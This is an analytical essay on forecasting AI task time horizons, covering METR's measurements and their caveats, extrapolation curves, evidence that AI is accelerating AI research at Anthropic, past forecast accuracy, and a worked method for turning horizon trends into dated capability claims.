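Recent models can complete checkable benchmark tasks that take a person about a 40-hour work week. That is 18 times as long as 2 hours 13 minutes, but both figures can be right because they measure different things.

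OpenAI's figures count a task as a success only if no human stepped in. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), an earlier OpenAI report, found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over six months had needed at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, agents completed over 70% of these tasks when people could help, compared with 35% alone. METR's agents also work alone, but METR specifies their tasks carefully so that nobody needs to step in. An agent that fails because it misread a researcher's vague request might have completed the task with a clearer description.

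The hours may also not be comparable, because METR's baseliners are new to each project. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know the company's code, a task that takes them two hours could take a METR baseliner 10 to 36 hours, based on the ratios from METR's own repository. That difference alone could explain most of the gap, though the ratios come from very few issues and may not hold for OpenAI's code.

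Success also varied with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. The overall success rate therefore depends on the mix of tasks. If researchers switched a fifth of their requests from the second kind to the first, it would rise by 11 percentage points without any improvement in the agents. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI cautions that a change in the mix may have affected its figures.

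The success rates are also somewhat uncertain. In the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. If results that are hard to check are also more often wrong, leaving them out makes the success rates too high.

Despite these failure rates, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. The delegation formula shows why this could make sense. At a 35% success rate, delegating a 5.7-hour task saves time on average if instructions and checking take less than two hours, even if the researcher has to redo everything after a failure. The saving is larger when a short intervention can rescue a failed attempt. This calculation ignores the price of the AI, which the horizon also leaves out.

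### When practice changes faster than the curve

Even so, longer horizons matter in practice. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, wrote in January that the models of late 2025 were an inflection point, where a small improvement "tips across an invisible capability line" and makes many harder coding problems solvable. METR's chart shows no such break. On TH1.1, the horizon grew from 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November, a little over half a doubling and slower than the average pace since 2024.

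The break-even point in the formula can produce this kind of change. If b is 0.8, those two horizons give success rates of 48% and 56% on a four-hour task. If instructions and checking take half as long as the task, delegating saves time only if the success rate is above 50%. A programmer who calculates correctly would do all such tasks by hand in August and delegate all of them in November, although the success rate has risen by only eight percentage points.

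Tasks have different break-even points, so one small improvement would not normally make a tool worth using for all of them at once. It can do so for many common tasks if their break-even points are similar. People may also be slow to notice that a tool has become worth using, and then switch together when colleagues recommend it.

Other improvements can make delegation worthwhile without lengthening the horizon. Work takes less time to check when the agent explains its changes clearly, and a team with good automatic tests can reject bad work in seconds. Both reduce c in the formula. Running several agents at once lets a person use time they would otherwise spend waiting.

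By early 2026, METR had trouble finding developers who would work without AI. It also noted that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was writing about 4% of the code changes on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. At OpenAI, the median researcher made only modest use of agents at the start of the year. By mid-August, the research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Several teams that helped researchers with technical problems had fewer people come to their office hours, and one team stopped holding them.

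Heavy use does not prove an equally large gain, and the developers in METR's first trial misjudged the effect of their own tools. Hours of agent work also include failed attempts and work that nobody would have paid a person to do. If an agent spends ten minutes building a chart that would have taken a researcher a day, the formula counts nearly a day saved, even if the researcher would never have made the chart by hand. In a survey about AI use around March 2026, METR (2026) therefore asked about the value of people's work separately from its speed, but warned that respondents struggle to answer such quantitative questions accurately.

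## How far can the curve be extended?

Faisal reports a working week of human time for the best recent models. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a working month of 167 hours is about two doublings away, and a working year of 2,000 hours is between five and six. At one doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach a one-month horizon in mid-2027 and a one-year horizon in mid-2028. At the original seven months per doubling, the dates would be early 2028 and early 2030.

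These dates assume that the horizon stays on the same kind of curve, that the computing power and research behind it keep growing as they have, and that a year-long task differs from an hour-long one only in length. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) use a 129-day doubling time to explore when companies might build their own software instead of buying it. They describe their projections as "an extrapolation, not a forecast of customer switching". Extrapolating the horizon alone, without predicting buying decisions, can also go wrong in several ways.

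### Curves that start out alike

On an exponential curve, every doubling takes the same time. Each doubling could instead take less time than the last, which would make growth faster than exponential, or more time, which would make it slower. The horizon could also level off at some maximum. In the table, each curve starts at 40 hours with the same initial pace. The 10% changes and the 1,000-hour ceiling are only examples.

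| Time from now | Every doubling takes 3.6 months | Each doubling 10% quicker than the last | Each doubling 10% slower than the last | Ceiling of 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 127 hours | 133 hours | 123 hours | 117 hours |
| 1 year | 403 hours | 576 hours | 324 hours | 296 hours |
| 2 years | 4,060 hours | 55,000 hours | 1,640 hours | 810 hours |
| 3 years | 41,000 hours | no limit | 6,200 hours | 980 hours |

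After six months, the highest figure is only 14% above the lowest. METR's confidence intervals have usually extended about a factor of two in each direction, so a difference that small would not be detectable. After one year, the highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of two, which is still hard to detect. After two years, they differ by a factor of nearly 70.

A ceiling is especially hard to detect in advance. In the last column, growth is slower than exponential by a fraction h/K, where h is the current horizon and K is the ceiling. At a horizon of 40 hours, with a ceiling of 1,000 hours, growth is only 4% slower than it would be without a ceiling. Past data therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the horizon will level off a few doublings from now. Moss found that four trend shapes fitted the TH1.1 data about equally well, as one would expect at this stage.

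### Would a general AI have an unlimited horizon?

Some forecasters think the curve's future shape can be settled by argument, even though the data cannot settle it. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, starts from METR's trend in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) and argues that the trend must eventually bend upwards. It reasons that AI systems will at some point outperform humans on tasks of every length, so the horizon should go to infinity. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so the doublings must become quicker.

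The model represents this with a parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor, which sets how much harder each doubling is than the one before. It measures difficulty in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If effective compute grows at a steady rate, the factor also sets how the time per doubling changes. Call the factor g and the length of the first doubling d. The time needed for n doublings is then

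d + dg + dg² + … + dg^(n−1) = d × (1 − g^n) / (1 − g)

When g is below 1, the doubling time shrinks towards zero, and infinitely many doublings take only d/(1 − g). If the first doubling takes 3.6 months, the horizon becomes infinite after three years with a g of 0.9, six years with 0.95, and 15 years with 0.98. With a g of 1, it stays finite. Nobody can measure g closely enough to choose between these values, because the difference between 0.9 and 0.95 would hardly show in the first few doublings.

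In METR's note on the limits of the measure, a main author of its original study accepts that there is a good argument for an infinite horizon. But he adds that there is little data on how sharply the curve will bend. Changing this one parameter in a forecasting model, he says, can move the predicted arrival of the first Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff, between 2028 and 2050. The late end of that range also depends on the model's other settings, and one of the model's developers gets 2035 from a plain exponential.

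A critic told the AI Futures Project that even a superintelligence would be a finite system, so its horizon might grow from ten years to 1,000 or 10,000 but would always be finite. A developer replied, agreeing that exponential growth is generally more common, but still thought faster-than-exponential growth was right for this trend.

Much of the disagreement comes from the fixed 50% threshold. An AI can outperform people on tasks of every length without completing half of the very long ones, because people fail long tasks too. METR's human baseliners had a measured horizon of about an hour and a half, though that figure is artificially low. If we defined the horizon as the longest task on which an AI does at least as well as a person, it would become infinite once the AI succeeded more often than people at every task length. Under METR's definition, the same AI might have a horizon of a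 few years.

So the argument is good evidence that a comparison with humans will break down at some point, but weaker evidence about METR's curve. It also doesn't show when the bend begins. The horizon could double at a steady pace for years and speed up only at the end, in which case an exponential would be the better forecast for most of the period.

Another response is to leave the horizon out of the model, as METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, does. Kwa considers the horizon too poorly defined to determine the growth factor. His model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model. In this model, the share f of AI research that AI can automate rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Humans do the remaining work, so research labour goes at most 1/(1 − f) times as fast. That limit is 2 when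 half the work is automated and 100 when 99% is.

The model's median date for 99% automation is 2032, even though its horizon never grows faster than exponentially and automation never reaches 100%. Kwa describes the parameter values as educated guesses, so the simpler model has its own uncertainties, such as how much more effective compute it takes to automate the next part of the work. Still, the model shows that an early date for automated research does not require an infinite horizon.

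### What could slow it down

The inputs to AI progress cannot keep growing at recent rates forever. The AI Futures Project lists limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy, any of which could slow the trend.

Between 2019 and 2025, the computing power used to train leading models grew three- to fourfold a year, and the horizon grew at about the same rate. If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, slower compute growth lengthens the horizon's doubling time. Kwa's simpler model assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, twofold in 2030, and then ever more slowly, reaching 25% a year in 2058. If the horizon grew at exactly the same rates, it would double every nine months until 2029, every 12 months in 2030, and every three years by 2058.

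A 2025 projection based on OpenAI's expected compute growth found that models could reach an 80% horizon of one month seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests. But the projection assumes that horizons will keep tracking compute as closely as they did up to 2025. A 3.6-month doubling time means that horizons grow tenfold a year, far faster than compute, so something other than compute now accounts for much of the progress.

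Reinforcement learning is the most obvious candidate, and part of its contribution may be a one-time gain. Suppose a company spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning. Increasing that part 50-fold would raise total training compute only about 1.5-fold. A further 50-fold increase would raise the total about another 17-fold. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training compute, it can grow only about as fast as the total.

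After two years of doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon is about nine times as long as it would have been at seven months per doubling. If the doubling time then returned to seven months, models would still reach every later milestone almost two years earlier than on the original trend.

Longer tasks may also be harder to train on. AI companies that want to train models on tasks lasting weeks face the same shortage of tasks as METR. Eli Lifland, who helped develop the AI Futures model, set his own median forecast at mid-2032 rather than the model's late 2030, partly because the model leaves out possible data shortages. His 90th percentile was 2085.

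### AI that speeds up AI research

The main reason to expect faster growth is that AI companies use their models to build better ones. If this makes researchers more productive, the next models arrive sooner and help even more.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR staff who worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, reviewing data on unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

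The public part of the estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

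The horizon doubles with about every five points on the original ECI. If the same relation holds for AECI, gaining points twice as fast should halve the doubling time. The public horizons show no such change. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025, and a year later the best public models had reached about 40 hours. That is three doublings, or one every four months. If the doubling time had halved from 3.6 months to 1.8, the horizon would have reached about 500 hours.

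Public models may be the wrong evidence for judging whether progress is accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that they could show a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress, but argues that Anthropic's internal models rule this out. An acceleration that began inside one company would take time to appear in a chart of released models from all companies. The METR suites might also be unable to detect it, because estimates of long horizons are so uncertain.

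Outsiders can examine the benchmark trend, but they largely have to trust METR's judgment about what caused the speed-up. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. METR tentatively guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

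### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling a company's overall rate of progress requires much more than doubling its researchers' productivity. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, and researchers mainly improve the algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. If each had supplied half of the old progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total, or 2.5 times as fast if they had supplied two thirds.

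Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour:

pace = √(labour × compute for experiments)

With a fixed amount of compute, making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, so the boost to labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for today is a factor of ten, close to the factor of 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report. METR's first trial with developers showed how wrong such self-reports can be, so the staff's figure adds only a little support to Cotra's estimate.

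In July, Kwa (2026) estimated the effect from a different starting point, Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so research need not have sped up eightfold. But if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model Kwa tried gave a productivity gain of more than twofold from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. AI-written code may well be longer than human code for the same result, which would lower the estimate.

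Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions whether compute for experiments stayed fixed. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Tripling the rate of progress would take about 7.4 times as much labour with the same compute, but only three times as much if compute for experiments also tripled. Taking this into account, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. METR's finding about *training* compute does not address this point, because experiments use separate compute.

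If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI is still an indirect cause. But a speed-up that needs more compute at every step will run into the same limits on chips and money as ordinary growth, while one that comes from labour alone could go further before it slows down.

METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra argues that if the gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation is based on one year of data from one company, and faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner. Chan and Huamani report that METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it might soon.

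The assessment also matters for Anthropic, whose safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

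Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its progress in October 2026. The companies may differ in how they use AI or measure progress. Either way, one company's doubled pace does not yet justify halving the doubling time for the whole industry.

### How earlier forecasts have done

Forecasters have now had enough time to be wrong in both directions:

| Forecast | Prediction | Result so far |
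|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | 50% horizon of one month (167 hours) by about 2030 | About 40 hours in late 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 80% horizon of about four hours at the end of 2025 | 25 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 50% horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026 | About 40 hours |
| Cotra, March 2026 | More than 100 hours at the end of 2026 | About 40 hours |
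| Slowdown forecasts, early 2026 | A return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027 | 3.6 months in METR's November fit |

METR's original forecast now looks too slow. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes in December 2024, and a 218-day doubling time would have brought the best models to about six hours by November 2026. Their actual horizon is more than two and a half doublings longer. Even if the doubling time returned to seven months, they would reach the one-month mark in early 2028. In January 2026, the METR author who wrote the note on limitations still thought the study had done well on its two most important numbers, the long-run slope and the 2030 date. The slope was a fair summary of the data up to 2025, but it has not held since.

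*AI 2027* made the opposite mistake and predicted that the horizon would grow faster than it did. A commenter in the thread started by tdo pointed out that the 80% horizon would have to grow roughly tenfold from GPT-5's level in about four months to reach the scenario's faster-than-exponential curve. It did not grow that fast, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80% horizon of only a little over an hour in Zhao's fit. Another commenter noted that the scenario also predicted a score of 85% on a programming benchmark by the end of August 2025, when the best actual score was 75%.

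Yet Mowshowitz argues that the speed-up METR found at Anthropic came several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates of the 2024 and 2025 doubling times were close to the later trend, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30% this year. A forecaster can therefore overestimate horizons while underestimating their effects. *AI 2027* may have assumed that AI needs a longer horizon to be useful in research than it does.

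The AI Futures Project's later revisions show how much its forecasts depend on modelling. In December 2025, it moved its median for full automation of coding later by three to five years, mainly because it changed how it modelled AI's effect on research, and less because of new data. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the developers, brought his median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 after METR released TH1.1 and tested several new models. He and Lifland also cut their assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months.

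Cotra's January forecast started from the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra set the median at 24 hours to allow for the possibility that the recent pace was faster, with the 20th percentile at 15 hours and the 80th at 40. The result is near the top of that range. The forecast was respectable, though too cautious about the faster trend.

Cotra abandoned the earlier forecast after seven weeks. The suite had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra then guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026. Going from 40 hours to 100 would take another 1.3 doublings, or almost five months at the current pace. The revision therefore seems to have gone too far, perhaps because the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was too high. The true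 horizon for today's models could easily be 20 hours or 80, and at 80 the revised forecast would be only slightly wrong.

Those who predicted a slowdown in early 2026 mostly expected the gains from reinforcement learning to run out. METR's latest doubling time shows no sign of this, but a fit over several years can hide a change in the last few months. If models reached 40 hours eight months after Opus 4.6, the doubling time over those months would depend on Opus 4.6's own horizon. If that was 12 hours, the doubling time would be 4.6 months, a mild slowdown. If it was eight hours and 20 minutes, as METR's shared-slope fit suggests, the doubling time would be 3.5 months, which is no change. Some of the slowdown forecasts run to the end of 2027, so it is too early to reject them.

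### What is a month-long task?

Even if a forecast of a one-month horizon were correct, it would be unclear what an AI with that horizon could do. The METR note gives the example of an AI with a three-year horizon, which might be able to replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or to do the whole project without any feedback. METR's tasks are all self-contained, so its data cannot be used to choose between these readings.

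The horizon also depends on how precisely a task is specified. By March 2026, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, and had moved a large game to a new platform. Cotra estimates that these projects would have taken a person weeks or months. But each had an unusually precise goal, and anyone can test whether a compiler works. Cotra thinks agents already had a horizon of more than 100 hours on such work, when their measured horizon on METR's less precisely specified tasks was about 12 hours. Agents can therefore already have a month-long horizon on one kind of task, but reach it years later than forecast on another.

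Cotra also doubts that many tasks are intrinsically a year long. A month-long project is easier to divide among several people than a small bug fix, and it may even go better if someone first plans it and splits it into parts. A year-long software project is often many shorter tasks put together. A mathematician who spends a year on a single conjecture may be one of the few exceptions.

If all long projects could be divided this way, an AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks could take on projects of any size. Some copies would manage and divide up the work, and others would do the parts. The horizon would then go from 80 hours to infinity without models learning anything new about year-long work. This is a more concrete reason to expect faster doublings than the general argument about superhuman AI.

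Cotra doesn't expect splitting a large project into smaller tasks to work completely. Workers benefit from understanding the whole project, and written instructions never capture everything. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. But AI agents are cheap to run and will do tedious work, so they can keep far more detailed records than human teams do and may be able to split up projects that people could not.

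Tom Cunningham of METR has suggested measuring a task by the calendar time a large team of people would need. Work that is long only because there is a lot of it would get a low value. This measure would also change the doubling time. Suppose a task above a certain length that takes one person four times as long takes a well-organised team only twice as long. Two doublings of the ordinary horizon would then equal one doubling in team time, so the same progress would appear half as fast.

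The developers of the AI Futures Project's model also disagree on how to count work that many people do in parallel, and on how long a horizon an AI needs before it can automate all the coding at an AI company. Kokotajlo thinks an AI doesn't need to handle every long project from the start, as long as its horizon grows faster than the tasks it has to do. Lifland is not sure he fully understands this argument. If one forecaster sets the required horizon at a month and another at a year, those requirements are about 3.6 doublings apart. Even if the two forecasters agree on the whole curve, their dates will differ by 13 months at the current pace, or 25 months at the original one.

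## How should a forecaster turn the curve into a capability claim?

Most caveats about time horizons amount to dividing the horizon by some factor. If models have half the usual horizon on some kind of work, they are one doubling behind there. If they have a tenth of it, they are 3.3 doublings behind, because 2^3.3 is about ten. A forecaster can therefore add up the caveats in doublings and convert the total into months at the end:

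1. Name the kind of task and the conditions.
2. Fix the required success rate.
3. Choose a starting horizon, with an interval around it.
4. Convert each difference between the starting horizon and the claim into doublings.
5. Multiply the total by a range of doubling times.
6. Add the chance that the trend breaks.

The fourth and fifth steps fit into one formula:

months = d × (log₂(t/h) + log₂(q/(1 − q))/b + log₂(r))

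Here d is the doubling time in months, t the human time of the target tasks, h the current 50% horizon, q the required success rate and b the steepness of the success curve. The factor r is how many times shorter the horizon is on the target kind of work than on METR's tasks. The middle term expresses the formula for stricter success rates in doublings. It is zero at 50% success and 2.5 doublings at 80% when b is 0.8.

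### What the claim has to specify

"AI will do month-long projects" is too vague for this formula. A usable version would be that a publicly available model completes 80% of self-contained software tasks that take a skilled newcomer 167 working hours, with no human help and with a program scoring the results. Changing any part of this can move the date:

| Change to the claim | Required horizon multiplied by | Doublings |
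|---|---|---|
| 80% success instead of 50% (b = 0.8) | 5.7 | 2.5 |
| 90% success instead of 50% (b = 0.8) | 16 | 4.0 |
| A month's work for someone who knows the project, not a newcomer | 5 to 18 | 2.3 to 4.2 |
| Operating a computer through its screen, not writing code | 40 to 100 | 5.3 to 6.6 |
| Arithmetic instead of geometric mean of baseliners' times | about 1.25 | 0.3 |

The factor for prior context comes from a handful of short issues in METR's own code. It is probably smaller for a month-long project, because a newcomer has time to learn the code. The last row uses METR's estimate that using arithmetic means would raise the average times by about 25%. That increase equals only one or two months of growth on the curve, so it makes sense to settle the success rate and the kind of work before the averaging method.

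A forecaster should also check the method used to measure the gap between two kinds of work. METR warns that its horizon estimates for benchmarks that publish only an overall score can be badly wrong if the horizon is far from the benchmark's median task length. A gap estimated this way at 40-fold could be 15-fold or 100-fold, and those two values are 2.7 doublings apart.

### Choosing the starting horizon

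The last TH1.1 figure on METR's chart is at least 16 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. Faisal reports a newer figure of a working week, or about 40 hours, for models such as GPT-6 Astra. That figure is second-hand and has no published interval, so it needs checking against another source.

A forecaster can use the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate a model's horizon. GPT-5 scores 150 on the index by definition, and Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166. The horizon has doubled with about every five-point increase, so 16 points are 3.2 doublings. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes on TH1.1, Astra's horizon would be about 33 hours. The estimate is 57 hours if a doubling takes four points and 23 hours if it takes six.

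A starting horizon of 40 hours with an interval from 20 to 80 is therefore reasonable. The interval also matches the historical size of METR's error bars, which METR gives as a factor of two in each direction. The months should strictly be counted from the model's release, but the example below starts from mid-November 2026, so its dates may be a month or two late.

### A worked forecast

The example assumes a 40-hour horizon, b = 0.8, and a doubling time between METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months and its original estimate of seven. Seven months is slightly slow even for the long-run trend, which METR estimates at 6.4 months with TH1.1.

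| Target | Doublings | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167-hour software tasks, 50% success | 2.1 | 7 months (mid-2027) | 14 months (early 2028) |
| The same tasks, 80% success | 4.6 | 16 months (March 2028) | 32 months (July 2029) |
| 167-hour tasks of a kind where the horizon is ten times shorter, 80% success | 7.9 | 28 months (March 2029) | 55 months (June 2031) |

Going from 50% to 80% success takes longer than going from 40-hour tasks to 167-hour ones. The increase in success rate takes two doublings if b is 1 and 3.3 if b is 0.6, and b differs between models. Depending on b, the date in the second row moves by up to five months at the faster pace and nine at the slower one. If METR has published an 80% horizon for the model, a forecaster can start from that and leave out the middle term of the formula.

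The older starting point gives nearly the same dates. From 16 hours in May 2026, reaching the second row takes 5.9 doublings, or 21 to 41 months, so the date falls between February 2028 and October 2029. Reaching the third row takes 9.2 doublings, or 33 to 64 months.

### Which uncertainty matters most

The interval from 20 to 80 hours spans two doublings, however far away the milestone is. At a middling five months per doubling, that is ten months of uncertainty about the date. The uncertainty from the doubling time grows with distance, by 3.4 months for every doubling still to go:

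| Doublings to go | Uncertainty from the starting horizon | Uncertainty from the doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 months | 3 months |
| 3 | 10 months | 10 months |
| 4.6 | 10 months | 16 months |
| 7.9 | 10 months | 27 months |

For milestones less than about 15 months away, better measurements of today's models would improve the forecast most. Beyond that, the doubling time matters more.

Estimates of the doubling time vary widely mostly because they cover different periods. Errors in human times contribute less. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, they changed the doubling time by less than 10%, which adds up to less than half a doubling over 4.6 doublings.

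For work that nobody has measured well, the difference between its time horizon and the horizon for software tasks can matter more than either. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Each order of magnitude takes 3.3 doublings, or 12 months at the faster pace and 23 months at the slower one.

Errors in the starting horizon and the recent pace can also push the forecast in the same direction. From GPT-4o's five minutes in May 2024 to 40 hours in November 2026, the horizon doubled every 3.4 months. If today's models have a 20-hour horizon instead, it doubled every 3.8 months, and 80% success on 167-hour tasks is 5.6 doublings away rather than 4.6. The wait grows from 15 months to 21. Treating the two errors as independent would make the range of dates too narrow.

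### Adding the chance of a break

A range of doubling times covers only futures in which the horizon grows at a steady pace within that range. The pace has clearly changed once, around 2024, in the almost eight years since GPT-2. If such changes happen at random about that often, the chance of another is about 16% over the next 16 months and 29% over the next 32. One event is a weak basis for estimating a rate, but leaving out the possibility of another change amounts to assuming that its chance is zero.

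Recent progress has outpaced forecasts of the task horizon for models that must answer without writing out any reasoning. *Think Fast*, which used data up to April 2026, gave a median forecast that this horizon could pass seven minutes by 2028 and estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up by the same team, finds that Astra's horizon is probably already 15 to 40 minutes. The full range is eight minutes to an hour because Astra nearly saturates the team's tasks, but even eight minutes is above the 2028 forecast.

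The other surprise was METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post from the AI Futures Project, infer from it that AI is now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%. That model already allowed for faster-than-exponential growth, so building acceleration into a forecast does not remove the need for this step.

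The simplest way to include a break in the trend is to give each possible future a probability. If a 1.7-fold speed-up spread to all companies and shortened the doubling time proportionally, the doubling time would fall from 3.6 months to 2.1. The probabilities below are only illustrative. The probability of a departure from the current pace is set higher than the 29% above because the Anthropic report and the limits on computing power are specific reasons to expect a change.

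| Future | Probability | 80% success on 167-hour software tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A doubling every 2.1 months | 15% | September 2027 |
| A doubling every 3.6 months | 55% | March 2028 |
| A doubling every 7 months | 20% | July 2029 |
| Growth stalls first | 10% | not before 2032 |

The chance of reaching the milestone is then 15% by the end of 2027, 70% by the end of 2028 and 90% by the end of 2029. These jumps are too abrupt, because the starting interval turns each date into a range. In the seven-month case, the date ranges from December 2028 to February 2030. A reader who disagrees with the forecast can point to the probability they would change.

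### When a caveat is not a delay

Adding 3.3 doublings for a tenfold gap assumes that the other kind of work improves as fast as software. If it improves at a different rate, the forecaster has to multiply the total number of doublings by that work's own doubling time. At the 20 months per doubling that METR found for driving, 7.9 doublings would take 13 years instead of two to five. The lag also grows with each doubling, by 3.4 months if the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months in software and every seven in the other field.

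Work inside AI companies may be such a case. Naam finds a 33-fold gap between benchmark-based 80% horizons and OpenAI's internal one. That is five doublings, which looks like a delay of 18 months at the current pace. But Naam finds that the gap widened between June and October, and if it keeps widening, the delay would be longer than 18 months. The gap is larger for the original *AI 2027* scenario, whose horizons are 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's, or almost seven doublings.

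The conversion also fails where human time doesn't predict success, because a horizon is well defined only if the success rate falls steadily as human time increases, which Nguyen and Fithian assume. On the job tasks that Mertens and colleagues studied, b was about 0.12. At that value, requiring 80% success instead of 50% would add almost 17 doublings, because the tasks that meet the higher threshold would be about 100,000 times shorter.

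For work like this, a forecaster should extrapolate the success rate at a fixed task length. The best models completed about 70% of 90-minute job tasks in the third quarter of 2025, and Mertens and colleagues estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. At that pace, the failure rate would fall from 30% to 20% in 1.3 to 1.6 years, so models should reach 80% success between late 2026 and spring 2027.

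Whether a forecaster can treat a caveat as a delay can depend on the success rate required. Suppose maintainers reject a third of the code that passes the tests, regardless of task length. They then accept at most 67% of a model's work, so no number of doublings gives 80% acceptance unless the code also becomes more acceptable to maintainers. If the forecaster requires only 50% acceptance, the same rejection rate looks like a delay of two doublings.

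Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, including the two with the highest ECI scores. A forecaster could check whether longer horizons would fix this by comparing failure rates on the shortest and longest tasks of the same kind. If models fail the short tasks nearly as often, something other than task length is limiting them, such as poor judgment or missing context.

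### Common statements and better ones

Many popular statements about the curve skip several steps of the procedure. Transformer, for example, describes widely shared posts that suggest or say outright that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

| Statement | What the data support | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| "AI doubles in ability every four months" | The horizon doubles, but ability has no agreed scale on which to double | "The length of software task that the best models complete half the time has doubled about every 3.6 months" |
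| "AI can do a week's work" | About 50% success on self-contained, checkable tasks | "The best models complete about half of the well-specified software tasks that take a newcomer 40 hours" |
| "AI can work alone for 16 hours" | The hours are human time, and agents usually finish much faster | "The model has an even chance on tasks that take a person 16 hours" |
| "AI will do month-long projects by 2028" | Plausible for checkable software tasks, with a date that depends on the success rate | "If the horizon doubles every 3.6 to 7 months, models will complete 80% of 167-hour software tasks between early 2028 and mid-2029" |
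| "AI will soon replace most knowledge workers" | The tasks cover little office work, and none requires working with colleagues | "Models can complete longer software tasks each year; the effect on jobs needs separate evidence" |
| "Other fields are two years behind software" | True of computer use in 2025, but driving was falling further behind | "In 2025, computer-use horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than software horizons and growing at a similar pace" |
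| "The new model is 10% better than the old one" | A 10% difference in horizon is far smaller than the measurement error | "The two models have similar horizons" |
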